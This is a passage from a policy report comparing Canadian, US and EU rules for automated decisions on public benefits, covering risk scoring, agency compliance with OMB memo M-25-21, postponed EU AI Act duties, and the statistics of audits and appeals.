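| Who may decide | Software alone | Software alone | A person must make the final decision | A person must make the final decision |
| Outside experts consulted | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who approves the system | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

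The deduction can change who decides. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 points for risk:

*95 ÷ 169 ≈ 56%, which is Level III*

*95 × 0.85 ÷ 169 ≈ 48%, which is Level II*

A person must make the final decision if a system scores 61 points for safeguards, but software may make it alone if the score is 62. Good safeguards reduce risk, but some, such as protecting personal data, do not make a wrong refusal less likely or less serious for the claimant.

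Another weakness of the scoring is that a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about its own system. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is sensible for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. Outside experts may notice gaps in the department's knowledge, but they aren't required for Level I systems.

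The directive covers software that follows written rules as well as AI, and even software that produces a summary for an official to read before deciding, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly, and software that only performs calculations or applies plain legal criteria such as a minimum age. The exception for calculations could be dangerous. Robodebt's averaging was a calculation, so a department with a similar scheme might conclude that it needed no assessment. That would be wrong, because averaging relies on a judgement that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

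In June 2025 the Government of Canada amended the directive to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The Button Newsletter reports that existing systems had until June 2026 to comply.

### The US minimum practices

As director of OMB, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set out seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The document is usually called M-25-21. For each high-impact use, a federal agency must:

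1. test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions
2. assess its likely effects, costs and benefits
3. monitor its performance and any harm it does
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. let users and the public give feedback.

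An agency that doesn't follow these practices must stop using the AI. In the assessment, the agency compares the AI with its existing process, has the results reviewed by someone who didn't help develop the system, and gets a signature from the official who accepts the risk. If a supplier won't share its code, the agency can still test the system by giving it cases and studying the outputs.

These rules have large gaps. M-25-21 does not count software that only follows human-written rules as AI, so it seems to exclude the rules that VA uses to grant survivors' claims, despite the defects that VA's inspector general found. It would also have excluded Robodebt's formula. Canada's definition is better because it covers such software, and a wrongful refusal harms a claimant just as much whether a programmer or a model produced the rule.

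Agencies can also skip the practices during a pilot of limited scale and duration, if their chief AI officer certifies the pilot. Canada makes no such exception for pilots that contribute to decisions about real people. For systems already in full use, a US agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it.

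Finally, M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. If an agency never tested the model that flagged a claimant for fraud, she can't rely on the memo to challenge the decision in court. Enforcement depends on OMB and the agencies.

### What agencies did by the April deadline

The deadline for applying the practices was 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, but some did not answer. The table covers some of the 28, based on their answers and any updated lists of AI uses they published.

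| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others from deployment |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact and had not met every requirement for another |
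| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no updated list and did not answer |

Reclassifying a system can be legitimate. The two systems that Energy reclassified, both at one laboratory, were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building custom versions of it. An assistant that helps staff write emails is probably not the principal basis for any decision about a person's rights. The SBA's position on its fraud pilot is harder to defend. Bracken reports that managers did not consider the pilot high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 lists detecting fraud against government services among the uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact. The SBA has since accepted all six of the inspector general's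 recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

The agencies that published nothing are the bigger problem, because they include some with the most power over people. Homeland Security, for example, uses the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The partial government shutdown, then more than 50 days old, may explain some of the department's delay. But Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration.

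Even the reports of full compliance come from the agencies themselves. NASA's list contradicted its spokesperson, and readers could discover this only because NASA had published the list. The State Department had met some of the requirements for its two remaining high-impact uses but listed no appeals process for either.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

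This is more specific than the US requirement for "suitable" oversight. It covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it doesn't mention incentives. An agency could also easily claim to give its reviewers "support" while allowing them three minutes a case.

A public body must also assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover how and how often the body will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The body must send the results to a regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval.

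The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which could tempt agencies to describe their software that way. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a model that scores individual claimants for fraud would be unlikely to qualify.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the Council of the EU approved a delay on 29 June (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a claimant in the EU has to rely mainly on national law and on data protection rules such as Article 22.

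### How much a clean audit proves

An assessment made before launch can cover only problems someone predicts. HMRC's assessment of its child benefit checks predicted a small burden on eligible families, but HMRC later suspended payments to thousands of them. An audit after deployment examines the decisions a system has made. In the OECD survey, 11 of 36 countries (31%) conducted such audits.

The OECD warns of "audit washing", in which a badly designed audit creates false confidence. Even an honest audit can do this if readers misunderstand the result. Suppose auditors pick 300 decisions at random from a million, check each one thoroughly and find no errors. The chance of that result depends on the true error rate:

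*chance of finding no errors = (1 − error rate)³⁰⁰*

If 1% of a million automated decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. Auditors who find no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but that still allows for nearly 10,000 wrong decisions. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong decisions, they would need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors.

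Errors that fall on one small group are even easier to miss. Suppose 1% of the people, such as those who live on one side of a border and work on the other, have records that the software often misreads. It gets half of their cases wrong and everyone else's right. That makes 5,000 wrong decisions in a million, an overall error rate of 0.5%. A random sample of 300 will contain about three people from this group, and the chance of finding no errors at all is:

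*0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22%*

More than one audit in five would find no errors even though the system was failing half of the group. The rest would usually find only one or two errors, which the agency could easily dismiss as isolated mistakes.

Auditors can avoid this by sampling more cases from the group. The table shows the highest error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors.

| How auditors choose 300 decisions | Limit for the small group | Limit for everyone else |
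|---|---|---|
| All at random | About 63% | About 1% |
| 150 from the group, 150 from everyone else | About 2% | About 2% |
| All from the group | About 1% | Unknown |

An even split makes the estimate for most people slightly less precise, but auditors learn much more about the group. If the software gets half of the group's cases wrong, auditors will find about 75 errors among the 150. They must then weight the results by the size of each group to estimate the error rate for the whole population. Without weighting, 75 errors in 300 decisions would suggest a rate of 25%, when the actual rate is only 0.5%.

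Targeted audits work only if auditors know which groups the software is likely to misjudge. HMRC could have guessed that flight records would be misleading about people in Northern Ireland. Complaints, unusual records and cases where officials overrode the software can point to other groups. Auditors should still choose some decisions at random, because nobody will think of every group.

Auditors need evidence that the software didn't use, such as a payslip from the claimant, or they will repeat its mistakes. An audit's findings apply only to the version of the model that made the decisions, so auditors need a new sample after a major update.

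An auditor needs the independence to report faults and the power to make the agency respond. Few countries provide both. According to the OECD, 30 of 36 countries have an oversight or advisory body for AI, but these bodies mostly write guidance, and fewer audit or enforce. Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies in only 28 of the 135 countries they studied.

### Why appeals miss most errors

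An appeal has an advantage over an audit, because the person affected often knows something that isn't in the file. She knows that she was at home when a travel record placed her abroad. But for an appeal to correct her case, she must suspect a mistake, decide that it is worth challenging, and win. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Half of them suspect a mistake, a fifth of those appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed:

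*10,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 700*

The agency can truthfully report that it corrects most of the wrong refusals that people appeal, while 9,300 people remain wrongly refused. Better appeal judges would not help much, because even if every one of these appeals succeeded, corrections would rise only from 700 to 1,000. If instead every refusal letter made the mistake obvious, and people who noticed a mistake appealed at the same rate as now, corrections would double to 1,400.

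Many people have understandable reasons not to appeal. Someone who has lost her income may need to spend her time looking for work. She may no longer have the documents she needs, as was true of many people under Robodebt, or she may worry that a complaint will bring more scrutiny. If the benefit is worth $15 a week, giving up may be sensible, but if 100,000 people each lose that amount, the total is $78 million a year.

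People who appeal are a poor sample of those the agency has wronged. They probably include more people with free time, legal help or a lot of money at stake. Their cases also provide very little evidence about wrong approvals.

Tribunals usually decide one case at a time. A member who hears a single appeal may be unable to tell that a model refuses foreign-born applicants more often than others, because the pattern appears only across many cases. Even when the fault is obvious, the ruling may help only the person who appealed, as happened with Robodebt.

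A successful appeal may reveal a fault that affects other people, so agencies should check for similar cases. If a claimant wins because the software misread a type of payslip, the agency should find every other claimant with that type of payslip and correct any errors without waiting for them to appeal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a similar approach, in which departments would record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of a system, and use these records to find and correct faults.

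The agency also has to track the right data. HMRC's problems were evident in phone calls from claimants, while its general count of complaints stayed flat. In the OECD survey, only eight of 36 countries had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about the government's use of AI.

### Whether these duties slow useful systems

The OECD counts failure to adopt AI as a risk, because a government may miss the chance to improve its services. It also warns that strong controls can stall innovation when agencies lack the skills, data and infrastructure to use AI well.

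Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a month and has a tool that would shorten each wait by two weeks. If an assessment delays the tool's launch by three months, 30,000 people wait two weeks longer. Now suppose the assessment would find a fault that wrongly refuses 1% of claims and would otherwise go unnoticed for a year. Launching without the assessment would lead to 1,200 wrong refusals. If each of those people lost six months of income, most observers would accept the delay. If the tool only sorted the post, and an error delayed a letter by a day, they would want it to start immediately.

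The example supports stricter requirements for systems that can do more harm, which Canada and the US both try to impose, but not exempting a harmful system because it is useful. An agency can also assess a tool while building it, so that the assessment adds much less than three months.

Limited evidence from the US suggests that the duties stop few systems. VA withdrew four high-impact uses from deployment and kept 90. VA reported these numbers itself, and they exclude the staff time spent on compliance and any projects that officials never proposed because of the paperwork. Even so, the rules don't appear to prevent agencies from using high-impact AI.

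Some of the delay that agencies blame on rules may come from a shortage of people who can assess models. An office where no one understands a model will take a long time to assess it and would also have trouble noticing when it went wrong, so waiving the assessment would get the system running sooner without making it any safer.

A pilot can resolve part of the conflict. An agency could try its tool on a small random sample of claims, have auditors check every decision, and learn within weeks whether waits fell and who was wrongly refused. The US exemption for pilots allows this, but it also allows a pilot with no audit. A better exemption would let agencies postpone the paperwork during the pilot while still requiring them to have decisions checked, and would end as soon as they expanded the system.
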